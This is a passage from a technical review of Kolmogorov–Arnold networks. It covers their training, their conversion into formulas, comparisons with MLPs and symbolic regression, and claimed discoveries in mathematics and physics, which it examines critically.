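The analysis covers only one layer, so Wang and colleagues also trained deeper networks. They trained them to fit sums of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, using 200 points. Large enough KANs learned nearly all the frequencies at the same time in 8,000 steps, while even deep and wide MLPs still had trouble with the higher ones after 80,000 steps. On random functions of two to four inputs, MLPs did better on smooth functions and KANs on rough ones.

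However, KANs also learn noise more readily. In the experiments with random functions, they overfitted more on complicated tasks, though ten times as much data reduced the problem. The grid also limits what a single layer can learn, because a curve cannot oscillate faster than its grid points allow. Spectral bias can also return when successive values in the data are correlated, according to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

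### Other curves

B-splines are slow to compute because the standard method builds each bump recursively from simpler ones. Li (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks*, replaced the cubic bumps with Gaussian bell curves centred on fixed points c:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Li replaced the cubic B-splines in the original KAN with Gaussian functions, which have nearly the same shape after rescaling, and called the result FastKAN. On a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, FastKAN computed the outputs 3.3 times as fast as an already optimised version of the original KAN, taking 223 microseconds instead of 742. When Li included the backward pass that training needs, FastKAN was only 1.25 times as fast. Accuracy on MNIST was about the same, although Li notes that MNIST is not the best test of a KAN.

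Li concludes that KANs are radial basis function networks, an older type of model that adds up bumps around fixed centres. This fits the matrix form of a KAN layer, but a classical radial basis function network measures the distance to a centre using all the inputs together, while FastKAN treats each input separately and stacks several layers. In addition, the Gaussians match B-splines only on evenly spaced grids, as *KANLib* (2026) points out. FastKAN rescales the inputs of each layer to keep them within range instead of adapting its grid to the data.

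Researchers have since tried many other curves. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, review Chebyshev polynomials, wavelets, and small MLPs that each compute one curve. Chebyshev polynomials suit smooth functions and need few coefficients, while wavelets suit sharp local changes. *Adaptive RBF-KAN* (2026) tests other bell-like functions in FastKAN. Unlike a B-spline, a polynomial changes everywhere when one coefficient changes, and families such as Chebyshev's work only for inputs between −1 and 1. Researchers usually squeeze the inputs into that range with tanh, which makes large inputs hard to tell apart. Azarpour and Kazemi (2026), in *SW-KAN*, propose a family defined for all positive numbers, but they also squeeze the inputs with tanh first. They cite a comparison of 18 polynomial families in which none was consistently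 best.

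## How a trained Kolmogorov–Arnold network is turned into a formula

A [2,5,1] KAN has 15 curves. Turning it into a formula means replacing each curve with a named function or removing it. Liu and colleagues first penalise the network during training so that most edges fade, then prune the nodes that no longer matter, replace the remaining curves with named functions (symbolification), and train the network again.

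The paper's worked example is again exp(sin(πx) + y²), for which a [2,1,1] KAN is enough. Alice, a hypothetical user, has only the data and doesn't know the formula, so she starts with a larger [2,5,1] network.

### Making the network sparse

To apply an L1 penalty to curves instead of weights, Liu and colleagues define the size of an edge function as its average magnitude over N input samples:

$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} |\phi(x^{(s)})|$$

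The L1 norm of a layer, $|\Phi|_1$, is the sum of these sizes over all its edges. Liu and colleagues found that penalising this sum was not enough to make a KAN sparse, so they added an entropy term:

$$S(\Phi) = -\sum_{i,j} \frac{|\phi_{i,j}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}\,\log\frac{|\phi_{i,j}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}$$

Each fraction is one edge's share of the layer's total. The entropy is highest when all the edges have the same size, and it is zero when a single edge has the whole total. The full training loss is

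$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Bigl(\mu_1\sum_l |\Phi_l|_1 + \mu_2\sum_l S(\Phi_l)\Bigr)$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are usually both 1.

Suppose a layer has four edges. The sizes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both add up to 4, so the L1 term is the same. The entropy is 1.39 for the first set and 0.35 for the second, so the entropy term favours the layer in which three edges have almost disappeared.

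Without the entropy term, Liu and colleagues got networks with many duplicate functions. In Alice's network, for example, one hidden node can compute u = sin(πx) + y², with exp(u) on the edge to the output. Five hidden nodes can do the same job if each computes v = u/5 and each output edge computes exp(5v)/5. Each layer has the same total L1 norm in both versions, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor one node over five. But the entropy of each layer is higher by log 5, or about 1.61, in the version with duplicates.

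### Pruning and naming the curves

In the drawing of a KAN, small edge functions are faint and large ones are dark. Pruning then removes whole nodes. Each hidden node has an incoming score, the size of its largest incoming edge function, and an outgoing score, the size of its largest outgoing one. Pruning keeps a node only if both scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. In Alice's network, this removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves a [2,1,1] KAN.

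Alice can now look at three curves: a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential. If she recognises them, she tells the software which function to put on each edge. If not, the software suggests candidates. The curves may be shifted or stretched, because the hidden node could hold 2u + 3 instead of u, with the next curve correcting for the difference. For each candidate function f, the software therefore fits four constants:

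$$y \approx c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

It searches over a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by linear regression.

Alice then trains the network again, but only these constants can change. When the loss falls to machine precision, the limit set by the computer's rounding errors, she concludes that the formula is right. The software prints

$$1.0\,e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$$

This final check is convincing, but it works only because the data have no noise and the library contains the right functions. With real measurements, the loss stops falling at the level of the noise, and several formulas may reach that level.

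Even in this example, the result depends on the settings. Some random seeds leave a larger network than necessary. If the grid is too coarse, several crude curves may combine to approximate one good curve, which makes them harder to interpret.

Putting the learned curves on the edges seems to make a network easier to read. Liu and colleagues also tried networks with ordinary weights on the edges and learned curves at the nodes, using the same toy formulas. These networks were much harder to read, probably because the weights left too much freedom in what the curves could look like. Yu and colleagues had found that a similar design matched or beat KANs at fitting formulas, so what makes KANs accurate may differ from what makes them readable.

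### The tools in KAN 2.0

*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, adds tools for getting knowledge into and out of a KAN. It criticises the first paper for equating interpretability almost entirely with formulas. Many systems in chemistry and biology are too complex for a formula, and it may be enough to know which inputs matter and which act together.

The most basic change is to add a node that multiplies. A plain KAN can multiply only indirectly, and the researchers admit that how it does so is "far from obvious" from the drawing. With a multiplication node, the network learns to multiply x and y directly, using only straight-line functions.

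A compiler called kanpiler turns a formula into a KAN. It breaks the formula into a tree of operations, then fits the tree to the layers of a network by adding edges that pass values on unchanged. It compiled all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset, which come from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. A scientist can compile an approximate law, enlarge the network and train it on data to find the corrections.

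Starting from a known law can also be a disadvantage. In one test, the researchers generated data from a nonlinear law for the stress in an elastic material, and compiled the linear law that holds for small deformations. For one component of the stress, training added only small corrections to the linear law, with a final loss of 0.007. Starting from random curves led to the correct form, with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The researchers suspect that the linear law lies near a poor local minimum. For another component, they recovered the right formula from the linear law after guessing which extra variable to add.

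The tree converter shows which inputs a function combines first. If f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), the effect of a small change in x₁ does not depend on x₂, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = 0$$

The converter applies tests like this to larger and larger groups of inputs and draws the result as a tree. It works on any function, so this kind of readability does not require a KAN. In two simple examples, both KANs and MLPs gave the correct tree after enough training. The researchers warn that the tree can depend on the random seed and the test thresholds. The derivatives may be wrong even when the outputs are right, because training only compares outputs.

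KAN 2.0's auto_swap tool reuses the neuron swaps from BIMT. Unlike BIMT's length penalty, the swaps change only the network's layout, not the function it computes. In one task, each of five outputs depended on its own pair of input bits. Swapping revealed the modules in both a KAN and an MLP, and those in the KAN were simpler. In another task, the network had to take a majority vote among three smaller majority votes. The KAN's modules were visible even before swapping, while the MLP's overall structure was still unclear afterwards.

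Finally, KAN 2.0 corrects a problem with judging edges by size. An edge can carry large values into a node that has no effect on the output. The new score therefore works backwards from the output:

$$B_{ij} = A_j\,\frac{E_{ij}}{N_j}, \qquad A_i = \sum_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the score of the edge from node i to node j, and $A_j$ is the score of node j, which is 1 if j is an output node. $E_{ij}$ measures how much the edge's values vary, and $N_j$ measures how much the node's values vary. If every edge leaving a node is flat, the node scores zero, and so do all the edges into it. In the formula (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², all four inputs matter equally. The old measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, whereas the new scores were equal.

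### One curve, several formulas

The four constants in symbolification make it easy for one function to approximate another. For example, 200 − 200 cos(0.1x) differs from x² by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1, so we can't tell from a curve learned on that range which formula is right. At x = 30, however, the first gives about 398 and the second gives 900.

The KAN 2.0 researchers ran into this problem with the kinetic energy of a particle near the speed of light. In suitable units, the energy is

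$$(1 - v^2)^{-1/2} - 1$$

They set the first step to be quadratic and let the network learn the second. The correct function, $x^{-1/2}$, was among the five best matches, but $x^{1/2}$ fitted slightly better. The researchers could rule out $x^{1/2}$ because they knew that the energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light. A scientist studying an unknown law may have no such knowledge.

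The user also chooses which functions the formula can contain. In a problem about localisation, where waves become trapped in a material, Alice allows only straight lines and parabolas. This keeps the formula simple but rules out every other type of function.

Different random seeds can lead to different formulas. The researchers trained KANs on the formula for relativistic mass, $m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, with two extra inputs, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1−β²). With one seed, the network used only m₀ and γ, which is the simplest answer. With another, it also used β. At low speeds γ is close to 1 + β²/2, so the two inputs carry much of the same information. To decide between them, the researchers removed each in turn and retrained the network. The typical error was 0.00065 when they kept β and 0.000002 when they kept γ.

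Sometimes several answers are correct. An oscillator that moves in two dimensions has three conserved quantities: the energy in each direction and the angular momentum. Three KANs trained from different random seeds each found a different one.

### What a hidden node means

A curve from an input to a hidden node is fairly easy to interpret because the input has a name, but a curve that leaves a hidden node is harder to interpret because its horizontal axis shows a quantity that the network constructed during training.

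Liu and colleagues see this as an opportunity. In relativity, the velocities u and v combine to give (u + v)/(1 + uv). They needed five layers to build this formula by hand, but pruning produced a KAN with two. They explain this with a quantity called rapidity, which turns the formula into a simple addition:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$$

They suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from the KAN. But this formula needs only one hidden node, and their pruned network had two, so the network may have found a different solution. They also note that such compact networks can be harder to interpret, because the information is compressed into a smaller space than people are used to.

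Boura and Konstantopoulos (2025), in *seqKAN*, had to interpret a hidden value that also depends on its own past. Their KAN processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a single number from each step to the next. They trained it to predict whether the energy of a pendulum is increasing while its string grows longer, without telling it the length of the string. From the drawing, they read off roughly

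$$\omega_{t-1}^2 + (\Delta\theta_t)^2 + (\Delta\omega_t)^3$$

where θ is the pendulum's angle, ω its angular velocity, and Δ the change since the previous step. To get this far, they ignored one faint edge and the scale of the curves, and assumed that the effect of earlier steps fades away.

The expression correlates almost perfectly with (sin(θ) · ω/Δω)², a close approximation of the known formula. This is true even for later times that were not in the training data. But the two expressions are not the same, and a correlation does not test whether the scale is right. Boura and Konstantopoulos also raise the concern that the comparison was possible only because the formula was already known.

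### Measuring the result

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, propose measuring symbolic fidelity, the share of a KAN's active edges that a short formula can match within a set tolerance. They trained a KAN with a multiplication node on sin(x)/x. The obvious solution is to put sin(x) on one edge, 1/x on another, and multiply them. The network predicted accurately, but its symbolic fidelity was 0%.

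The multiplication node itself allows this to happen. For any function g that is never zero,

$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \bigl[\sin(x)\,g(x)\bigr]\cdot\left[\frac{1}{x\,g(x)}\right]$$

so the two edges can have endlessly many pairs of shapes without changing the output. Splines are flexible enough to learn almost any of them. Multiplication nodes make some formulas easier to read, but they introduce this ambiguity whenever both factors depend on the same input.

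Bagrow and Bongard address this by introducing the named functions during training. Each edge can combine functions from a library with an ordinary spline, and a penalty on the number of active terms encourages the network to use few. On sin(x)/x, symbolic fidelity rose to 100%. Across their other tests it was generally higher than for standard KANs, and the models were often much smaller. They acknowledge that the score can favour their method, because the functions used for training may overlap with those used for scoring. The score also covers only single edges, and the formula for a whole network can be cumbersome even when every curve has a simple one. The KAN 2.0 researchers likewise expect KANs to be readable only when they are fairly small.

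Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of stability in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, using ten equations from the Feynman dataset and a library of 25 functions. They compared two methods. The standard method replaces each edge with the function that best fits its curve, without checking how the replacement affects the rest of the network. The other method tries every function on an edge, briefly retrains the whole network each time, and keeps the function that gives the lowest overall loss.

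The standard method was unstable. On one equation, its mean squared error averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, which suggests that one seed failed badly. On the same equation, the new method averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Sovrano and colleagues also varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. On another equation, the median error was 9.49 with the standard method and 0.02 with the new one, which in this case started from a FastKAN, the variant with Gaussian bumps.

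Versions of the new method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, training a FastKAN and replacing its edges one by one in the standard way worked best, so the shape of the original curves matters too. The new method also takes a lot of computation. Trying 25 functions for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per edge, whereas a normal stage of training took 200 steps for the whole network.

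These results measure how well the final formulas predict, but a formula can predict well without being the right one. The standard method may also do better in practice, because Sovrano and colleagues turned off its optional preference for simple functions. They turned it off because a hand-made simplicity score could decide between functions that fit almost equally well.

### Compared with symbolic regression

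A scientist who wants a formula could skip the neural network and use symbolic regression, which searches for formulas directly. PySR, a widely used program, does this by genetic programming. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and selects those that fit best.

Liu and colleagues argue that symbolic regression is brittle because it either finds the formula or fails, and a failure gives the user little to work with. They claim that a KAN will "always return something useful", because the user can look at the curves, form a hypothesis and test it. Their clearest example is exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a rapidly oscillating function common in physics. Symbolic regression cannot find this formula unless its library includes J₀. A KAN can still learn the shape of J₀ as a spline and show that the formula has separate parts for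 x and y.

That is a real advantage when the right function is missing from the library. But much of the argument rests on Alice, who is hypothetical, and symbolic regression does not always fail so completely. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares a KAN with PySR on a formula for the masses of subatomic particles. The inputs are two properties of each particle, isospin (I) and hypercharge (Y). PySR did not find the known formula, but it did return

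$$M = 80.0\,I^2 - 189.5\,Y + 1111.5$$

with a typical error of 3.2 MeV, on masses of around 1,000 MeV. The KAN's formula had an error of 1.1 MeV. When the researchers also gave PySR the terms I², Y² and I(I + 1), its error fell to 0.75 MeV, lower than the KAN's, although it still missed the known formula. They prefer the KAN's results because they are compact and physically meaningful. This is a reasonable standard for a scientist, but it is easier to apply when the right answer is already known.

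The strongest results against PySR come from *KAN-SR* (2025), a hybrid that uses KANs to guide symbolic regression. The paper reports how many equations each method recovered from a version of the Feynman dataset. A harder test added dummy variables, which do not affect an equation's output.

| Equations | PySR | KAN-SR | PySR, dummy variables | KAN-SR, dummy variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.0% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
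| Medium | 30.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| Hard | 4.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

KAN-SR recovered more equations than PySR in every group, and its results worsened much less when irrelevant inputs were added. The PySR figures come from an earlier study, so the two methods may have had different computing times or settings. KAN-SR also adds a symbolic search to the KAN, so the comparison does not measure how well a plain KAN would do. Even with the search, KAN-SR missed 88% of the hard equations.

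## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on problems from mathematics and physics

The equations in the Feynman dataset come from textbooks, so a program that recovers one has found nothing new. Scientists would rather have a network that helps them find new relations, which is what Liu and colleagues have in mind when they call KANs collaborators. To judge their demonstrations and later ones, we need to know how much of the answer people already knew and how much the user supplied along the way.

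### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot in a suitable geometry. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is an even whole number.

A team at Google DeepMind had already trained an MLP to predict the signature from 17 other invariants. Three of them mattered most: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$. Mathematicians then noticed that the signature closely follows a quantity they called the slope:

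$$\text{slope} = \frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2 + \mu_i^2}$$

They went on to prove a bound on the difference between the slope and twice the signature.

Liu and colleagues knew all this when they gave the same problem to a [17,1,14] KAN, with one output for each possible signature. With about 200 parameters, it was right for 81.6% of the test knots, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 parameters.

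We can learn little about KANs from the difference in size, because the MLP was much larger than it needed to be. In a note added later, the KAN paper reports that a lab at Georgia Tech reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters, a public but unpublished result. The KAN scored 1.6 percentage points higher than that network but used more than three times as many parameters.

The KAN did make it easy to see which inputs mattered. In the drawing, the curve for $\mu_r$ was dark, those for $\mu_i$ and λ were fainter, and the rest were barely visible. A KAN with only these three inputs still reached 78.2%. DeepMind's analysis had ranked $\mu_i$ highest, so Liu and colleagues tested each part separately. Accuracy was 65.0% with $\mu_r$ alone and 43.8% with $\mu_i$ alone. The slope formula helps explain the difference. If λ is positive, the slope has the same sign as $\mu_r$, and $\mu_i$ appears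 only as a square, so it cannot affect the sign.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a formula. The table compares their results with the slope. The last column gives r², which is 1 if a formula's values have a perfect linear relationship with the slope.

| Formula | Accuracy | r² with the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, found by mathematicians | 83.1% | 1 |
| [3,1] KAN | 62.6% | 0.897 |
| [3,1,1] KAN | 71.9% | 0.934 |
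| [3,2,1] KAN | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 0.997 |
| One [3,1] KAN divided by another | 77.8% | 0.977 |

The formula from the [3,2,1] KAN is slightly more accurate than the slope and almost perfectly correlated with it. But it is a nest of exponentials, sines and tangents with more than 20 fitted constants, and few people would recognise the slope in it. Liu and colleagues got something readable only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. Scaled so that the top matches that of the slope, their formula is

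$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2 + 0.74\,\mu_i^2 + 0.65\,\mu_i}$$

This resembles the slope, apart from the extra term in $\mu_i$ and the unequal weights on the two squares. The result depended heavily on the assumption, which is easier to make for someone who has seen the slope. Dividing one KAN by another also imposes a ratio. That formula omitted $\mu_i$ and was still right for 77.8% of the knots.

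The mathematicians also proved a theorem, whereas a formula that predicts the signature of most knots in a dataset is at best a reason to look for one.

### Searching without a target

DeepMind's researchers had to choose which knot invariant to predict, and they chose the signature. There are 262,142 ways to divide the 18 invariants into inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by training a KAN to tell real knots from fake ones.

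They made the fakes by shuffling each invariant separately across the dataset. This keeps the distribution of each invariant but breaks any relation between them. The network was an [18,1,1] KAN whose last curve they fixed as a narrow bell with its peak at zero. It can therefore accept a knot as real only if

$$g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_{18}(x_{18}) \approx 0$$

where each $g_i$ is the learned curve for one invariant. Anyone who can name the curves can read off a relation between the invariants.

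Liu and colleagues trained 200 of these networks, using two penalty strengths and 100 random seeds for each. The results fell into three groups. In one, the active inputs included the signature, λ and $\mu_r$, so this was the dependence that DeepMind had found. Another contained three curves shaped like logarithms, which combine into

$$V = \mu_r\,\lambda$$

where V is the cusp volume. This is true by definition. In the last group, two curves were mirror images of each other, which suggested that a quantity called the injectivity radius is proportional to the length of a short closed path in the space around the knot. The researchers plotted the two quantities and saw that twice the radius is an upper bound on the length, which is also well known.

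The paper states that "we have not discovered anything new yet". Still, the networks found real relations without anyone choosing a target, which is some evidence that the method works. The method is limited because a single hidden node can express only relations that split into a sum of one-variable functions. The full slope formula does not split this way, since its denominator mixes $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$. Each network also finds only one relation, which depends on the seed, so a user cannot tell when all the relations have been found.

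### Where waves stop spreading

In a perfectly regular crystal, an electron behaves like a wave that extends through the whole material, so it can carry a current. Disorder can confine the wave to a small region, an effect called Anderson localisation. In three dimensions, a critical energy called the mobility edge separates the confined waves from the extended ones. It helps explain why some materials conduct and others insulate.

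Some one-dimensional chains also have a mobility edge if their sites follow a pattern that never quite repeats. Liu and colleagues simulated chains for which theorists had already derived the edge exactly. They measured how far each wave spreads by its fractal dimension:

$$D = -\frac{\log \sum_n |\psi_n|^4}{\log N}$$

Here N is the number of sites, and $|\psi_n|^2$ is the share of the wave at site n. If the wave is spread evenly, each share is 1/N, the sum is N × 1/N² = 1/N, and D is 1. If the whole wave sits on one site, the sum is 1 and D is 0.

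The KAN must predict whether a wave is extended or confined from the chain's settings and the energy. Alice, the paper's hypothetical user, fixes the last curve as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The mobility edge is then where the sigmoid's input is zero, so setting a formula for that input to zero gives a formula for the edge.

#### An easier model

In the generalised Aubry–André model, the true edge is

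$$\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$$

where E is the energy, λ the strength of the pattern and α a number that sets its shape. Alice's [4,2,1,1] KAN is right 98.7% of the time. It ignores the fourth input, the pattern's starting point, which indeed has no effect on the edge. Most of the curves look straight or parabolic, so she allows only those two kinds. Accuracy rises slightly, and the software returns a formula. Scaled so that the coefficient of λ is 2, as in the true edge, it is roughly

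$$0.93\,\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2.41 + 0.16\,\alpha^2 + 0.07E^2 + 0.04\,\alpha + 0.03E = 0$$

The two largest terms with variables are the right ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could drop the small terms and round the other coefficients to small whole numbers, which would bring her close to the truth. But the result depends on how she scales the equation first. At the scale used here, the three main terms round to the true formula, but if she makes the coefficient of αE equal to 1, the constant is −2.59 and rounds to −3, which is wrong. She could resolve this by refitting the three main terms to the data.

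#### A harder model

In the modified Aubry–André model, distant sites also affect each other, and p sets how quickly this effect fades with distance. The true edge is

$$E + e^p - \lambda\cosh p = 0$$

where cosh p is the average of $e^p$ and $e^{-p}$. The table follows Alice's attempts to find it.

| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a [4,2,1,1] KAN | about 75% |
| Train a larger [4,3,1,1] KAN | 98.4% |
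| Let the software name all its curves | 97.1% |
| Prune the larger KAN to [4,2,1,1] instead | 97.7% |
| Make every curve straight or parabolic, except those for p | 97.7% |
| Use cosh for the remaining curves | 96.9% |
| Use parabolas for them instead | 95.4% |
| True formula, for comparison | 98.6% |

The paper's table lists 96.6% for the cosh version. The pruned network has the same shape as the one that reached only 75%, so the small network was large enough, but its training had failed to find a good solution.

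Alice's simplest formula has parabolas throughout. Scaled so that the coefficient of E is 1, it is roughly

$$E + 1.42 + 1.75\bigl((0.3p+1)^2 - 0.71\lambda - 0.86\bigr)^2 = 1.22\,(0.83\lambda + 1)^2 + 0.56\,(p + 0.04)^2$$

This formula correctly has E on its own, but otherwise it does not look like the true formula. The version with cosh doesn't either, because its cosh terms are inside squares and it has no separate exponential.

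Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that users can adjust, giving up some accuracy for simpler formulas. But the true formula here is both simpler and more accurate than anything Alice found, and the fall in accuracy was a sign that her assumptions were wrong. She also had to guess cosh herself, which is much easier for authors who know the answer than for a real student.

### Relativity and rapidity

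The evidence that a KAN rediscovered rapidity is weaker still. Liu and colleagues base this claim on their pruned KAN for combining velocities, which has two layers, the number needed to add rapidities.

The paper converts velocities to rapidities with arctan, but the correct function is artanh, the inverse of tanh. If u and v are both 0.5, the velocity formula (u + v)/(1 + uv) gives 1/1.25 = 0.8. Adding the rapidities and converting back with tanh also gives 0.8 if they were computed with artanh, but about 0.73 if they were computed with arctan. This looks like a slip in the text and does not affect the trained network.

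A bigger problem is that the paper's only evidence is the network's two-layer shape. Liu and colleagues do not show that the learned curves match artanh and tanh. The network's typical error was about 0.001, so it had not learned an exact formula. Artanh would be hard to reproduce with a spline anyway, because it grows without limit as a velocity approaches the speed of light.

### Conserved quantities, Lagrangians and a black hole

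*KAN 2.0* applies its new tools to several more problems in physics. One is to find conserved quantities, such as energy, that stay constant as a system moves. If the state z changes at the rate f(z), a quantity H is conserved when

$$f(z)\cdot\nabla H(z) = 0$$

For an oscillator with position x and momentum p, the rate of change is (p, −x). The energy (x² + p²)/2 has gradient (x, p), and the dot product of the two vectors, px − xp, is zero.

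The researchers trained KANs to satisfy this condition for the two-dimensional oscillator, and runs with different random seeds produced its three conserved quantities. They supplied the equations of motion, so the network did not have to learn them from measurements. They also chose a hidden layer with two multiplication nodes, which is what each textbook formula needs, since the two energies are sums of two squares and the angular momentum $xp_y - yp_x$ is a difference of two products. The condition alone does not determine these formulas, because the square of a conserved quantity, or the sum of two, is also conserved.

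The next task was to learn a Lagrangian, a function, usually kinetic energy minus potential energy, from which one can derive a system's equations of motion. The researchers trained a KAN to predict a pendulum's acceleration, starting it with the correct kinetic energy because random starting curves made training unstable. The KAN then learned the potential energy, 1 − cos q, where q is the angle. For a particle near the speed of light, it also found the right potential energy, but the researchers had to use their knowledge of relativity to choose the correct kinetic energy.

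The black-hole example mainly shows how precise a KAN can be. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole has a hidden symmetry that physicists took 17 years to uncover by redefining time. Liu and Tegmark had earlier trained an MLP that found this change of coordinates in minutes. The MLP reached a loss of 10⁻⁸, while the KAN got stuck at 10⁻³. The KAN had learned the correct curve on one side of a point and its negative on the other, which is also a valid solution except where the two meet. About one seed in three gave a smooth curve. The researchers then trained a KAN to copy the MLP's solution and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which lowered the loss to 10⁻¹⁵.

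The researchers knew the answers to all these *KAN 2.0* problems in advance. In its example of stress in an elastic material, *KAN 2.0* warns that "prior knowledge skews the process" and that recovering the exact formula is not the main point. The paper values the software for making guesses easy to test, which is more modest than claiming discovery.

### Particle masses and complex dynamics

KANs have spread quickly in the sciences since 2024, but much of this work does not aim to find new laws. Faroughi and colleagues divide the work into learning from data, modelling with known physical laws, and learning operators, which turn one function into another. When KANs are used to model with known laws, training includes the governing equations, so the goal is usually to solve them.

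When researchers look for formulas, they often test KANs on known ones. *Deep Legendre Transform* (2025) uses KANs to compute the Legendre transform, which rewrites a function in terms of its slope. For three test functions, the KANs returned the correct formulas, apart from rounding, using a library of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.

*Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* uses real measurements, but very few of them. The formula applies to families of particles, and the main family has only four distinct masses. The researchers copied each mass 1,000 times to stabilise training, which they acknowledge adds no physical information.

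The known formula gives the mass in terms of isospin I and hypercharge Y:

$$M = aY + b\left[I(I+1) - \tfrac{1}{4}Y^2\right] + c$$

The KAN returned a sum of two squares, which the researchers rearranged by hand into

$$M = -188.26\,Y + 39.14\,I(I+1) - 17.03\,Y^2 + 1115.50$$

This has the right terms, but the coefficient of Y² should be −39.14/4, or about −9.8. More algebra cannot correct that coefficient, because the four masses determine all four coefficients. A formula of this form could therefore fit any four masses, so the good fit is not evidence for the law. The known formula has only three constants, which leaves one prediction to test against the data.

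A second family of particles provides a better test. The researchers trained a KAN on three of them, with noise added to represent measurement errors, and left out the fourth, the omega baryon. The KAN found a straight-line relation between mass and hypercharge and predicted a mass of 1,678.6 MeV for the omega; the measured mass is 1,672 MeV. The prediction is good, but an ordinary straight-line fit to the same three masses gives about 1,684 MeV, which is also within 1%.

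Karn and Kumar (2026), in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics*, trained KANs on six dynamical systems in the complex plane, using data generated from formulas such as $z^2 + c$ and sin(z) + c. They compared each learned curve with eight candidate functions and used the most common matches to identify the type of formula, which they did correctly for all six systems.

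A correct name is still a long way from the equation. If z = x + iy, then

$$\sin z = \sin x\cosh y + i\cos x\sinh y$$

A full formula therefore needs cosh, sinh and two products. Neither cosh nor sinh is among the eight candidates, so Karn and Kumar could identify the system as trigonometric but could not write down how it moves. Their MLP was also more accurate on all six systems, though it had 16 times as many parameters.

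### Looking for something new

None of these works reports a previously unknown relation that a KAN found and others later confirmed, though one may exist elsewhere in the large and growing literature. The KAN's ranking of $\mu_r$ above $\mu_i$ did disagree with DeepMind's, but both quantities were already in the slope formula.

The closest candidate is *Bridging Theory and Data* (Lu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which trained KANs to correct the errors of existing nuclear mass models, so the networks had to learn something those models had missed. The data covered 2,340 measured nuclei. The inputs were the numbers of protons and neutrons, plus two quantities calculated from them that represent pairing and shell effects.

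The KAN reduced the typical error of WS4, a leading model, from about 0.29 to 0.205 MeV on nuclei held out for testing. The abstract's figure of 0.16 MeV is close to the error on the training nuclei, so it overstates how well the correction works on new ones. The same approach improved five other models. For one of them, the test error was about a third of the original error.

However, Lu and colleagues chose the test nuclei at random, so most probably have close neighbours in the training set. This makes the test easier than predicting the masses of nuclei far from any that physicists have measured. Models of how stars produce heavy elements need many such masses, to within about 0.1 MeV.

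The possible discovery, which did not come from a textbook, concerns errors in WS4. The curves for the proton number were larger than those for shell effects, pairing and the neutron number. Lu and colleagues suggest that the KAN is correcting a systematic error in how WS4 treats the electrical repulsion between protons.

But the size of a curve is weak evidence for it, which is why *KAN 2.0* replaced this measure. The size also depends on the curve's height, which is arbitrary. Heavier nuclei also tend to have more protons and more neutrons, so the network may be able to use one number in place of the other. Retraining the KAN without each input in turn would give a better ranking. To confirm the hypothesis, physicists would have to change the repulsion term in WS4 and check that the error shrinks, including for nuclei measured after the change.

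## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks against ordinary networks at equal cost

Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs are not only more readable than MLPs but also more accurate for their size. That claim depends heavily on the MLP chosen for comparison. On the knot problem, DeepMind's MLP had used 300,000 parameters, but one with 60 came close to the KAN. Other researchers have since compared KANs and MLPs on dozens of tasks. Their results conflict, partly because they define equal cost differently.

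### The original accuracy claims

Liu and colleagues began with five functions that they knew a KAN with smooth curves could represent. These were the Bessel function J₀(20x), the product xy, the familiar exp(sin(πx) + y²), a function of four inputs, and a function of 100 inputs:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sin^2\frac{\pi x_i}{2}\right)$$

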